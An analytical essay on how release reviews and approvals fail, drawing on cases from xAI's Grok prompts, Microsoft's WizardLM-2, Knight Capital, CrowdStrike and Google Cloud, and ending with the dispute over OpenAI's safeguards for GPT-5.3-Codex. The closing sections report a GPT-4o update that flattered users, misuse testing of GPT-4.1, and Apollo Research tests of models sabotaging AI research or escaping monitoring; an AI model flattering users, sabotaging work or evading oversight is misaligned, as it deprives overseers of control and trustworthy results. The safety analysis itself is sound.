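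A complete set of prompts would still not show many of the ways xAI can change Grok's answers. The Decoder reports that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. When someone asked for more openness about these controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

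### Accident, unawareness and deliberate bypass

The employees in these incidents seem to have had different intentions. Whoever leaked the first xAI key presumably meant to publish some code, and Microsoft's researchers meant to share some models. Both incidents look like accidents. The employee who changed Grok's prompt in February did so deliberately but, by Babuschkin's account, didn't realize they should ask. xAI's word "circumvented" suggests the person behind the May change knew about the review and avoided it, though the company gave too little detail to be sure.

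Intent affects which remedies could work. Training helps people who don't know a rule. It helps much less with slips, since most programmers already know not to publish keys, and it won't stop someone who has decided to ignore the rule. Stopping that person requires software that blocks the change, for instance until a second person authorizes it.

Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word on intent. xAI's two accounts both blame one unnamed person, which is convenient for the company because it draws attention away from how that person was able to act alone. Intent is also unclear in Microsoft researchers' 2024 release of the WizardLM-2 model without a required test, and in Microsoft's disputed trial of GPT-4 in India.

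### How much freedom teams need

There is a good case for letting teams act on their own. A chatbot that is insulting people needs a new prompt within minutes, and a committee that meets once a week can't approve one that quickly. Teams also know their own work best. If Microsoft's researchers had asked a central reviewer for permission to share some image-recognition models, the reviewer would probably have agreed, without knowing that the same account held two colleagues' backups. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told The Record that many development teams need to move huge amounts of data and work on public projects, which makes such leaks hard to monitor and avoid. Google's engineers also found with launch reviews that people tend to bypass a process that gets in their way.

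These arguments justify giving teams the rights they need to do their jobs, but most of the damage came from rights that went well beyond that. Microsoft's researchers only needed to let people read some model files, but they also let the whole internet delete 38 terabytes of other data until 2051. The xAI employee's program is very unlikely to have needed access to 60 models. Microsoft could have stored its public models in a separate account, as Wiz recommends, without slowing down the researchers' sharing.

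Somebody has to set up narrower rights and update them whenever the work changes, and links that expire will break at inconvenient times. This nuisance is probably why people choose the broadest option, but it is still far less of a burden than sending every shared file to a central reviewer.

The right to edit a system prompt is harder to narrow, because a single sentence can affect all of a chatbot's answers. A staged rollout can limit the harm from a bad prompt, but a second person should still read each new prompt before it goes live. The review can be quick if a colleague is on call to do it. Restoring the previous prompt could be exempt from this review, since someone has already reviewed that prompt and the aim is to stop the harm as fast as possible.

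## Skipped checklist steps and approvals given without scrutiny

An approval process will fail if people skip steps, even if nobody tries to bypass it. Sometimes the omission is visible because a test result is missing from the record. In other cases, somebody ticks the box or signs the form without doing the work, and the record looks the same as it would after a careful review. Deadlines cause some of these omissions, but people also skip steps when they have plenty of time, because nobody told them about the step or because skipping it has never caused trouble.

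### The missing test of WizardLM-2

On April 15, 2024, a Beijing-based team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, a surviving copy of the models' description page, lists three sizes. The team made the largest, which had 141 billion parameters, by further training a model from the French company Mistral AI. In the team's own comparison, it was only slightly behind a version of GPT-4, then one of the best models in the world.

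Microsoft took the models down within hours. Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024) quotes the team's apology on X: "We accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The missed item was toxicity testing, which measures how often a model produces insults, threats and other abusive text. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process.

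That is believable, since a research group that publishes a few times a year gets little practice with the rules. But it explains only why the team forgot, not why nobody else noticed before the upload. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), an extract from a report by The Information, cites an employee who said that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve any AI model before publication. Microsoft had described a narrower role to the British government, in which only models above agreed capability thresholds went to the board.

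If the employee was right, either the team published without the board's approval, and so skipped much more than one checklist item, or the board approved the model without seeing a toxicity result. Microsoft declined to comment for 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, so outsiders can't tell which happened. In both cases, the team could upload the files without completing the test because no software blocked the upload.

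### What the copies were like

Several people who had downloaded the models before Microsoft deleted them soon reposted copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. The withdrawal also made the models more popular. OctoAI, which hosted the largest one, noted in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that Reddit users were clamoring for a model they presumed was toxic.

Anthropic demanded that copies of its leaked code be taken down. Microsoft probably had little legal basis for doing the same with WizardLM-2, because the team had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the material. The copy on Hugging Face shows 9,808 downloads in one month. In February 2026, almost two years after the withdrawal, the model-testing site NC Bench (2026) could still run WizardLM-2 through a commercial host.

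According to Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*, the team promised to run the missing test and release the model again. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published the result or officially re-released the model, so tests by outsiders are the best guide to what Microsoft would have found.

OctoAI worked with Vijil, a company that sells AI testing, to give WizardLM-2 9,900 provocative prompts in nine categories. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, with higher scores meaning less toxic output. The Mistral model it was built on scored 89.46. The gap was widest for insults, where WizardLM-2 passed 96.5% of the tests and the Mistral model passed 75.6%. OctoAI reports a score of 92.93 for a third model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but this must be a mistake, because that model's category scores average about 98.5. WizardLM-2 therefore scored about the same as Mixtral,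 a chat model that nobody had withdrawn.

OctoAI was offering WizardLM-2 to customers, so it had a reason to want a good result. Vijil's prompts also mainly tested whether a model turns abusive when provoked, not whether it will help someone who wants abusive text. *Probing AI Safety with Source Code* (Narayan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models by asking them outright to make a text more toxic. It found that 46.2% of WizardLM-2's outputs were toxic, in the middle of a range from 0% to 84.4%.

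So the model was probably no worse than others that companies had released on purpose, and skipping the test seems to have done Microsoft little harm beyond embarrassment. But the team couldn't have known this when it uploaded the files.

### How small omissions add up

Even careful staff will occasionally miss a step on a long checklist. Suppose a checklist has ten steps and staff complete each one 98% of the time. If the omissions are independent, staff complete all ten in 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of releases. Nearly one release in five goes out with at least one step missed, although a manager who looked at any single step would see a 98% completion rate. At 70 launches a week, which Google sometimes reached, about 13 would have a missed step.

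Staff are less likely to complete a longer checklist in full. If they complete each step 98% of the time, they complete every step of a 20-step list in only 67% of releases. To complete every step of a ten-step list in 95% of releases, they would have to complete each step about 99.5% of the time.

Skipped steps probably cluster in the same releases, as wrong file settings do. Fewer releases would then be incomplete than if steps were skipped independently, but each incomplete release would miss more steps. WizardLM-2 may be an example, if the team missed the board's approval as well as the test.

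### When omissions come to seem normal

Most omissions do no harm, which makes them hard to eliminate. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the resulting drift away from standards "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. They analyzed the damage, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttles kept returning safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers judged each new case against the damage they had already accepted.

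In Vaughan's account of NASA, engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, with formal reviews and signatures at each stage, but their idea of what was acceptable had shifted. This is more worrying than workers getting used to breaking rules, which is what people often use her phrase "normalization of deviance" to mean. An auditor who checked only whether NASA's reviews had taken place would have found little wrong.

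The same drift can happen with a release test. Suppose one release in 20 has a serious fault that the test would reveal. If a team skips the test on ten releases, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them has such a fault. The team may well then conclude that the test is a waste of time. But ten releases without a fault are weak evidence for that, since this outcome is more likely than not even when one release in 20 is faulty.

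Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, is a better example of this pattern than the WizardLM-2 team, which blamed its omission on unfamiliarity rather than habit.

### The server that Knight Capital missed

Knight was not a technology company, but its failure came from an ordinary software update. Outsiders know far more about it than about most such incidents because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the SEC's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

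Knight used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and the feature could no longer detect when it had filled an order. Nobody retested it, presumably because nobody meant to use it again, and the defect did no harm until 2012.

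In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that switches a feature on. Knight installed the code on the router's eight servers over several days from July 27, and a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software, but there were none for the router.

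This staged rollout probably revealed nothing, because customers' orders for the new program did not start arriving until August 1.

When the market opened that morning, seven servers handled the orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it could not detect when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

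Knight's staff had a chance to stop this. Starting at about 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, which had probably never caused a problem before.

Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, but this made those servers run Power Peg too. The old version had been harmless a week earlier only because no orders then carried the flag. Restoring an earlier version is safe if its inputs haven't changed. Similarly, a chatbot's earlier system prompt may no longer suit the model if the company has retrained it since.

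The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have prevented the episode. This seems right, since comparing the software on eight servers takes a few minutes, and a script could do it without relying on anyone's memory.

### Nine signatures

Knight's formal process included several reviews of its risk controls. An SEC rule required brokers to control the risks of automated trading and their chief executives to certify every year that the controls complied. Knight's compliance staff listed the controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight's written procedures required a senior member of each business unit to approve the review work and a compliance analyst to check it twice a year. Employees disagreed about whether some of these procedures required them to evaluate the controls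 or just confirm that they existed.

In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive didn't notice, and apparently neither did the eight senior employees who had signed a supporting report with a similar error. The SEC found that the mistake was unintentional, and better wording would not have prevented Knight's failure in August. But nine senior people signed documents that lacked the statement the rule requires, so their signatures are poor evidence that anyone had examined the controls.

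Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company changed that system and added an item to its disaster recovery checklist telling staff to check the test data. It did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send bad orders. Google's practice of basing checklist questions on past disasters carries the same risk if the questions are too specific.

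Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had lost in those 45 minutes.

### What happened when hospitals adopted checklists

Software companies rarely publish how often their staff complete checklists or what difference the checklists make. Hospitals have better data because they routinely record deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The surgical team goes through them at set points before and after the operation.

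*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients who had surgery before and after a checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered far more surgery and had far less impressive results. It asked hospitals when they had adopted a checklist, then compared the three months before with the three months after.

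| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Sample before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| Sample after | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% to 7% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither fall in Ontario was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. A modest benefit is still quite possible, because the margin of error on deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of dying to a 3% increase. But that range excludes anything like the near-halving at the eight hospitals. Ontario's patients also faced less than half the risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

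Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, offered a different explanation in an editorial published with the Ontario study. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), he doubted that hospital staff had carried out the checks as often as they reported. Ontario had made the checklist mandatory, but a nurse or surgeon could tick the boxes without doing the checks.

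Evidence from elsewhere makes his doubt reasonable. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a study based on watching operations, found that teams did not use the checklist as they should and that compliance differed between surgical specialties. Nancy Baxter, who had worked on the Ontario study, later co-wrote *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), which examined how hospital staff handle checklist reporting. The title describes the reporting process as a moral hazard, a situation in which people take more risk because somebody else bears the consequences.

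Poor compliance can't be the whole explanation, though. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the teams at the eight hospitals did not complete every item either, and their patients still did much better. Some people therefore credit a change in the hospitals' culture rather than the list. Joining a program to make surgery safer may have made staff more careful in ways unrelated to the 19 items. The study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effect of the list from the effect of a change in culture.

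A Scottish study did have a comparison group, patients who did not have surgery. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of checklist research, the study covered millions of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014 and linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths among surgical patients. The comparison group showed no similar improvement. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety program, so the fall can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

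Checklists probably help when the people using them want them to work, and ordering staff to fill in a form may achieve very little. A technology company can't force its staff to care, but it can ask for evidence that only doing the step produces, so that someone who forgot the step can't mark it complete by mistake. For a toxicity test, this evidence could be the scores, the prompts and a fingerprint of the exact model tested.

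### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring a second signature is a common remedy, and at Knight a second reviewer would probably have been enough to prevent the failure. A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses are defects that neither can see, perhaps because both are reading the same incomplete description of the release. These make up 10% of all defects. Of the other 90%, each reviewer independently misses one in nine, so both miss 0.9 × (1/9)², or 1.1% of all defects. Together the reviewers miss about 11% of all defects, nearly three times as many as in the first case.

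| Reviewers | Missed if independent | Missed with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When reviewers share blind spots, adding a third reviewer of the same kind barely helps, and even a hundred more could not bring the miss rate below 10%. The source map in Claude Code was probably this type of defect, since no number of programmers reading the proposed code changes would have seen it.

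These sums also hold only if reviewers work just as hard when someone else will check too. If two reviewers are each a little less careful and miss 35% instead of 20%, they jointly miss about 12% even with no shared blind spots. This may be part of what went wrong with Knight's certificate, since each signer could assume the others had read it properly.

Companies get more from extra reviewers by giving them different material. For example, one can read the code while another tries to break the finished product without seeing the first reviewer's notes.

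### Whether outside approval prevents failures

The best-known research on outside approval found no evidence that formal approval is linked to fewer failed changes, even though an approver from outside the team should in principle have different blind spots from the people who wrote the software. Failed changes are those that damaged a service and needed repair. The research, *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), surveyed almost 1,000 people and was produced by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud that studies how companies deliver software. Respondents in organizations where a senior manager or a committee outside the team had to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to belong to the group with the lowest performance.

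According to DORA, slow approval encourages large releases. A team that waits weeks for a committee saves up its changes and releases them together, so more can go wrong at once. DORA says its data supported this explanation. In its current guidance, DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. It warns against the common habit of adding approvals after a failure.

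The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval committees than it seems. DORA's measure of performance combines how often a team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team repairs faults and how many changes fail. A committee takes time, so it lowers a team's score on speed almost by definition. The result on failed changes is more useful for judging safety, but the survey's failure to find a benefit does not prove that there is none.

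Cause and effect could also run the other way. DORA says that organizations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so troubled teams could have more approvals than healthy ones even if the approvals were helping. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also did worse than smaller ones, which DORA attributes to both heavy procedures and software whose parts depend too closely on each other. A survey taken at one point in time can't easily separate the effects of these two causes.

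The respondents weren't a random sample either. DORA found them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so they mostly came from organizations that already knew the methods DORA recommends. The statistical link between change approval and performance was also weaker than most of the others in the report. One sentence about DORA's earlier research seems to say that heavy approval was associated with fewer failures, but the next paragraph contradicts it, so it is probably a wording mistake.

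Even if DORA is right about ordinary software, its advice may not apply to releases that a company can't take back. The best teams in the survey typically restored service within an hour of a failure. For them, a missed fault does little harm, so waiting three weeks for a committee isn't worthwhile. A company can't repair published model weights in an hour, as Microsoft found with WizardLM-2. DORA also still accepts a role for senior sign-off on business decisions that trade speed against risk, and publishing the weights of a powerful model is surely one of these.

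Another survey result applies more directly to WizardLM-2. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. This result has the same statistical weaknesses as the finding about committees, but acting on it takes little effort and carries little risk. Microsoft's researchers said they did not know the new process, and somebody could have explained it to them in an afternoon.

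### Reviewing code that AI has written

Peer review, which DORA prefers, works only if reviewers have time to read the changes. AI coding tools make this harder because they let programmers produce changes much faster, while reviewers still read at the same speed. For example, a reviewer with two hours a day and eight changes to review can spend 15 minutes on each. If the number of changes triples, each gets five minutes. The reviewer may still approve nearly all of them, and the records won't show that the reviews became shallower.

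Companies can give some of the reading to an AI reviewer, which doesn't tire over the day. But if the same model wrote the code, it will probably overlook some of its own mistakes, and repeated reviews may miss the same ones. A different model might catch more of them, as might tests written from the product's requirements by someone who hasn't looked at the code.

A company can measure how well these checks work by planting known faults in a sample of unreleased changes and counting how many its reviewers find. Comparing the faults that each reviewer missed would also show how often they miss the same ones, and so whether another reviewer is worth the delay.

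## Changes that fall outside the review

Reviewers can't look at everything, so every company exempts some changes, such as new settings, data files, experimental models and versions that only staff will use. These changes can go out unreviewed without anyone bypassing the process. This becomes a problem when a change's type or label determines whether it gets reviewed, because a type of change considered minor can still have major effects.

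### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, Rapid Response Content, was configuration data that listed patterns of suspicious behavior for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike designed it for quick responses to new attacks and stresses that it "is not code or a kernel driver". A program called the Content Validator checked these files, and CrowdStrike then sent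 them out without a staged rollout.

The fault that caused the July 2024 outage dated from February, when version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor introduced a new template for detection patterns. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The 12 automated test cases did not reveal the mismatch because they all had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The template also passed a stress test in March, and the four patterns CrowdStrike released in March and April worked as expected.

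At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which looked for something specific in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed it because the validator was also built to expect 21 values from the sensor. On customers' computers, the list had only 20 values, so the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes after releasing it. By then, it had disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

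CrowdStrike says it released the July patterns because of the March test, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier patterns. None of this was evidence about the 21st field. The earlier patterns all had a wildcard in that field, so releasing more like them would not have tested it either.

Exempting such updates makes sense in an emergency. The usual argument is that attackers move fast, and customers may suffer if their protection arrives a day late. But CrowdStrike exempted everything in the same file format, including the July update, which was routine. Its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and a delay of a few hours would probably have done little harm.

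The exemption also extended to an outside check. Microsoft's certification program tests each new version of the sensor, but only with the content files current at the time. Files that CrowdStrike sends out later run on the certified sensor without having gone through those tests.

CrowdStrike now sends each new pattern to a small group of machines first and watches the results before widening the release. Customers can choose when and where they receive the updates. The company also fixed the mismatch, made the sensor check the length of the list, and added tests that use a non-wildcard value in each field.

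### Google Cloud's policy change

The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025 shows that releasing code in stages is not enough if the data that controls the code can change everywhere at once. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The failure was in Service Control, a system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorized and within the customer's quota. On May 29, Google added code for extra quota checks and rolled it out region by region. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so the faulty code never ran in that time.

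The code could not handle missing data. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that keeps new code off until engineers turn it on, usually for a few users or regions at a time. However, Google had included a "red button" for turning off the new checks in an emergency.

At about 10:45 am Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google copies quota data to every region almost instantly so that they all apply the same limits, and the blank fields reached all regions within seconds. Service Control crashed in each region, restarted, and crashed again.

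Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the red button within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disabled Google's public status page, so customers got their first notice about an hour after the crashes began. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the incident lasted about seven hours and affected companies including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

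Google says that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging, but that depends on whether anyone made the relevant kind of policy change before engineers finished turning the flag on region by region. Otherwise, the code would have looked fine everywhere, and the blank fields would still have crashed every region on June 12. Google also promised to spread such data gradually and check for problems along the way, which deals with this more directly. Testing the new code with deliberately incomplete policies would have helped too.

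At both companies, engineers had tested the code, but its fault caused no harm until new data activated it. The old trading code on Knight Capital's servers posed the same danger because it did nothing until certain orders switched it on. A review of the code alone doesn't cover how it will behave with data written later.

### Why exempt changes cause so many failures

Exempt changes can cause most of a company's failures even if the company is right that each one is low-risk. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and sends the 100 riskiest to reviewers. If 5% of the reviewed changes have a serious fault and reviewers catch 90% of those faults, an average of 0.5 faulty changes a month get through. If only 0.2% of the 900 exempt changes have a serious fault, an average of 1.8 get through, because nobody reviews them.

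| | Reviewed | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 900 |
| Chance of a serious fault | 5% | 0.2% |
| Expected faults | 5 | 1.8 |
| Expected faults that reach users | 0.5 | 1.8 |

An exempt change is 25 times less likely to be faulty than one that requires review, yet exempt changes account for 78% of the faults that reach users. Reviewing every exempt change would prevent about 1.6 faults a month but give reviewers ten times as much work. They would probably become less careful and miss more faults in the risky changes, which could cancel much of the gain.

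A staged rollout is an easier remedy because software can do most of the work. If every change goes to 1% of machines first, and a crash there stops the rollout automatically, a fault like CrowdStrike's affects only those machines. Companies have good reason to exempt small changes from human review, but that reason doesn't apply to staging. Real emergencies are an exception, and a company can require someone to declare the emergency before a change skips staging.

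A rule that triggers a review for "major" changes also needs to define "major". Google Cloud requires an approved design document for "all major changes", but a policy entry with a few blank fields is tiny by most measures. A better measure would be how many users a change could affect if it went wrong and how fast it would reach them. By that measure, any change that Google copies worldwide within seconds is major.

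Google had another failure of this type on February 27, 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change disrupted the safety filter for all its Gemini models, and customers got errors for almost two hours. Google promised to add "mandatory validation checkpoints" to its rollouts, which suggests that it had not required them for this kind of change, even after the June 2025 outage.

One of Google's remedies from June would be risky for a safety filter. The company said that Service Control should "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks down. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers use more than they paid for, but if a safety filter failed open, users would get unfiltered answers.

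### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

What a developer publishes about an AI model's safety can depend on how it labels the model. Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most intelligent model, but called it "experimental". At first, only subscribers could use it in the Gemini app. 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users* reports that Google opened it to everyone four days after the announcement.

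Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than existing models. Google told them on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate".

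Google's reason was that it publishes technical reports only on models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025). It publishes a detailed report once per model family, after general availability, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025).

The case for this rule is that a report on an early version soon goes out of date, and that developers learn a lot from a limited trial. But a trial that includes every user of a free app is not really limited. The 2023 promise covered major public releases, and a company's most capable model seems to be one if anyone can use it.

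Google's exemption may have covered only the paperwork. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US think tank, thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them and was withholding the results until full release. Google's statement supports the second possibility, but for three weeks outsiders had no results to check it against. Bankston also worried that one report per model family would leave out versions that Google retrains for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

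Google was able to delay a release when it thought a model required it. In May 2025, Google said in *Gemini 2.5* that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation.

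OpenAI's reasoning is fairly sound for dangerous capabilities. If a stronger model stays below the risk thresholds, a weaker one probably does too, although it could be better at some tasks. The reasoning doesn't work for behavior. A less capable model may be easier to misuse, and behavior can worsen without any gain in capability, as it did when a GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users.

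There is some evidence that GPT-4.1's behavior had worsened. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a security company, ran over 1,000 simulated tests and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI first used instructions that had worked well for GPT-4o, although OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit ones. SplxAI then tried OpenAI's recommendations, but they did not solve the problem.

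Another weakness of a trigger that depends on a developer's best model is that the developer can raise the threshold by releasing a better one. If it launches three models in a month, all stronger than anything it sold before, only the best is at its frontier and triggers a review. A fixed threshold, or a comparison with the models customers already use, would avoid this.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

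In February 2026, OpenAI and one of its critics disagreed about what a trigger in the company's safety framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes code and carries out long programming tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. In one test, a set of simulated network attacks, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor.

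The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that the High rating required. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group saw the release as a breach of SB 53, which requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

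OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

The disputed clause is in the framework's table of risks and safeguards. For models with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires robust protections "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The clause does not mention autonomy, but the next column, which describes the risks, includes the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The concern is that an autonomous model could get around the systems that confine and monitor it, and so undermine OpenAI's control over all other risks.

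OpenAI's reading has some logic. Safeguards are supposed to address risks, and the only risk in that row that clearly calls for misalignment safeguards depends on the model being autonomous. If it isn't, there is little for those safeguards to address.

The text supports the Midas Project's reading, though. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the list of safeguards. Misuse safeguards apply "for external deployment", and misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added autonomy as a condition in the same way. The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy, in which OpenAI said it would decide, as the category matured, how this capability should affect its governance, including milestones for deployment safeguards. This suggests that autonomy was not yet supposed to determine which safeguards applied.

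That entry also calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model rates High "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI could answer that the entry is about autonomous models and lists only potential responses. A literal reading would also have covered earlier OpenAI models, several of which the company already treated as High for biology.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, is useful because its author was not trying to win a dispute. It interprets High cyber capability as "probably" triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. At least one careful reader therefore found The Midas Project's reading natural, though not certain.

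Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, its evidence on autonomy was weak. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and expert judgment, including its Safety Advisory Group's. The system card describes the simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in a separate benchmark from the AI testing company Irregular. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

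OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two capabilities. It applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule out High capability, but did not apply the misalignment safeguards because the model had not demonstrated autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards under its own reading.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI another reason for caution. When Apollo instructed models to sabotage AI research in tests, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found little covert deception, but warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI had made such an argument about autonomy.

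The Midas Project has the better reading of the clause, but its case also has a gap, and it has not proved a breach. The clause covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so selling the model to customers would not by itself trigger it. The group would have to show that OpenAI's staff used the model widely without the safeguards. Wide use is likely for a coding model at a software company, but the public argument was mostly about autonomy.

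No regulator or court appears to have decided the question. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In September 2026, the Midas Project also complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

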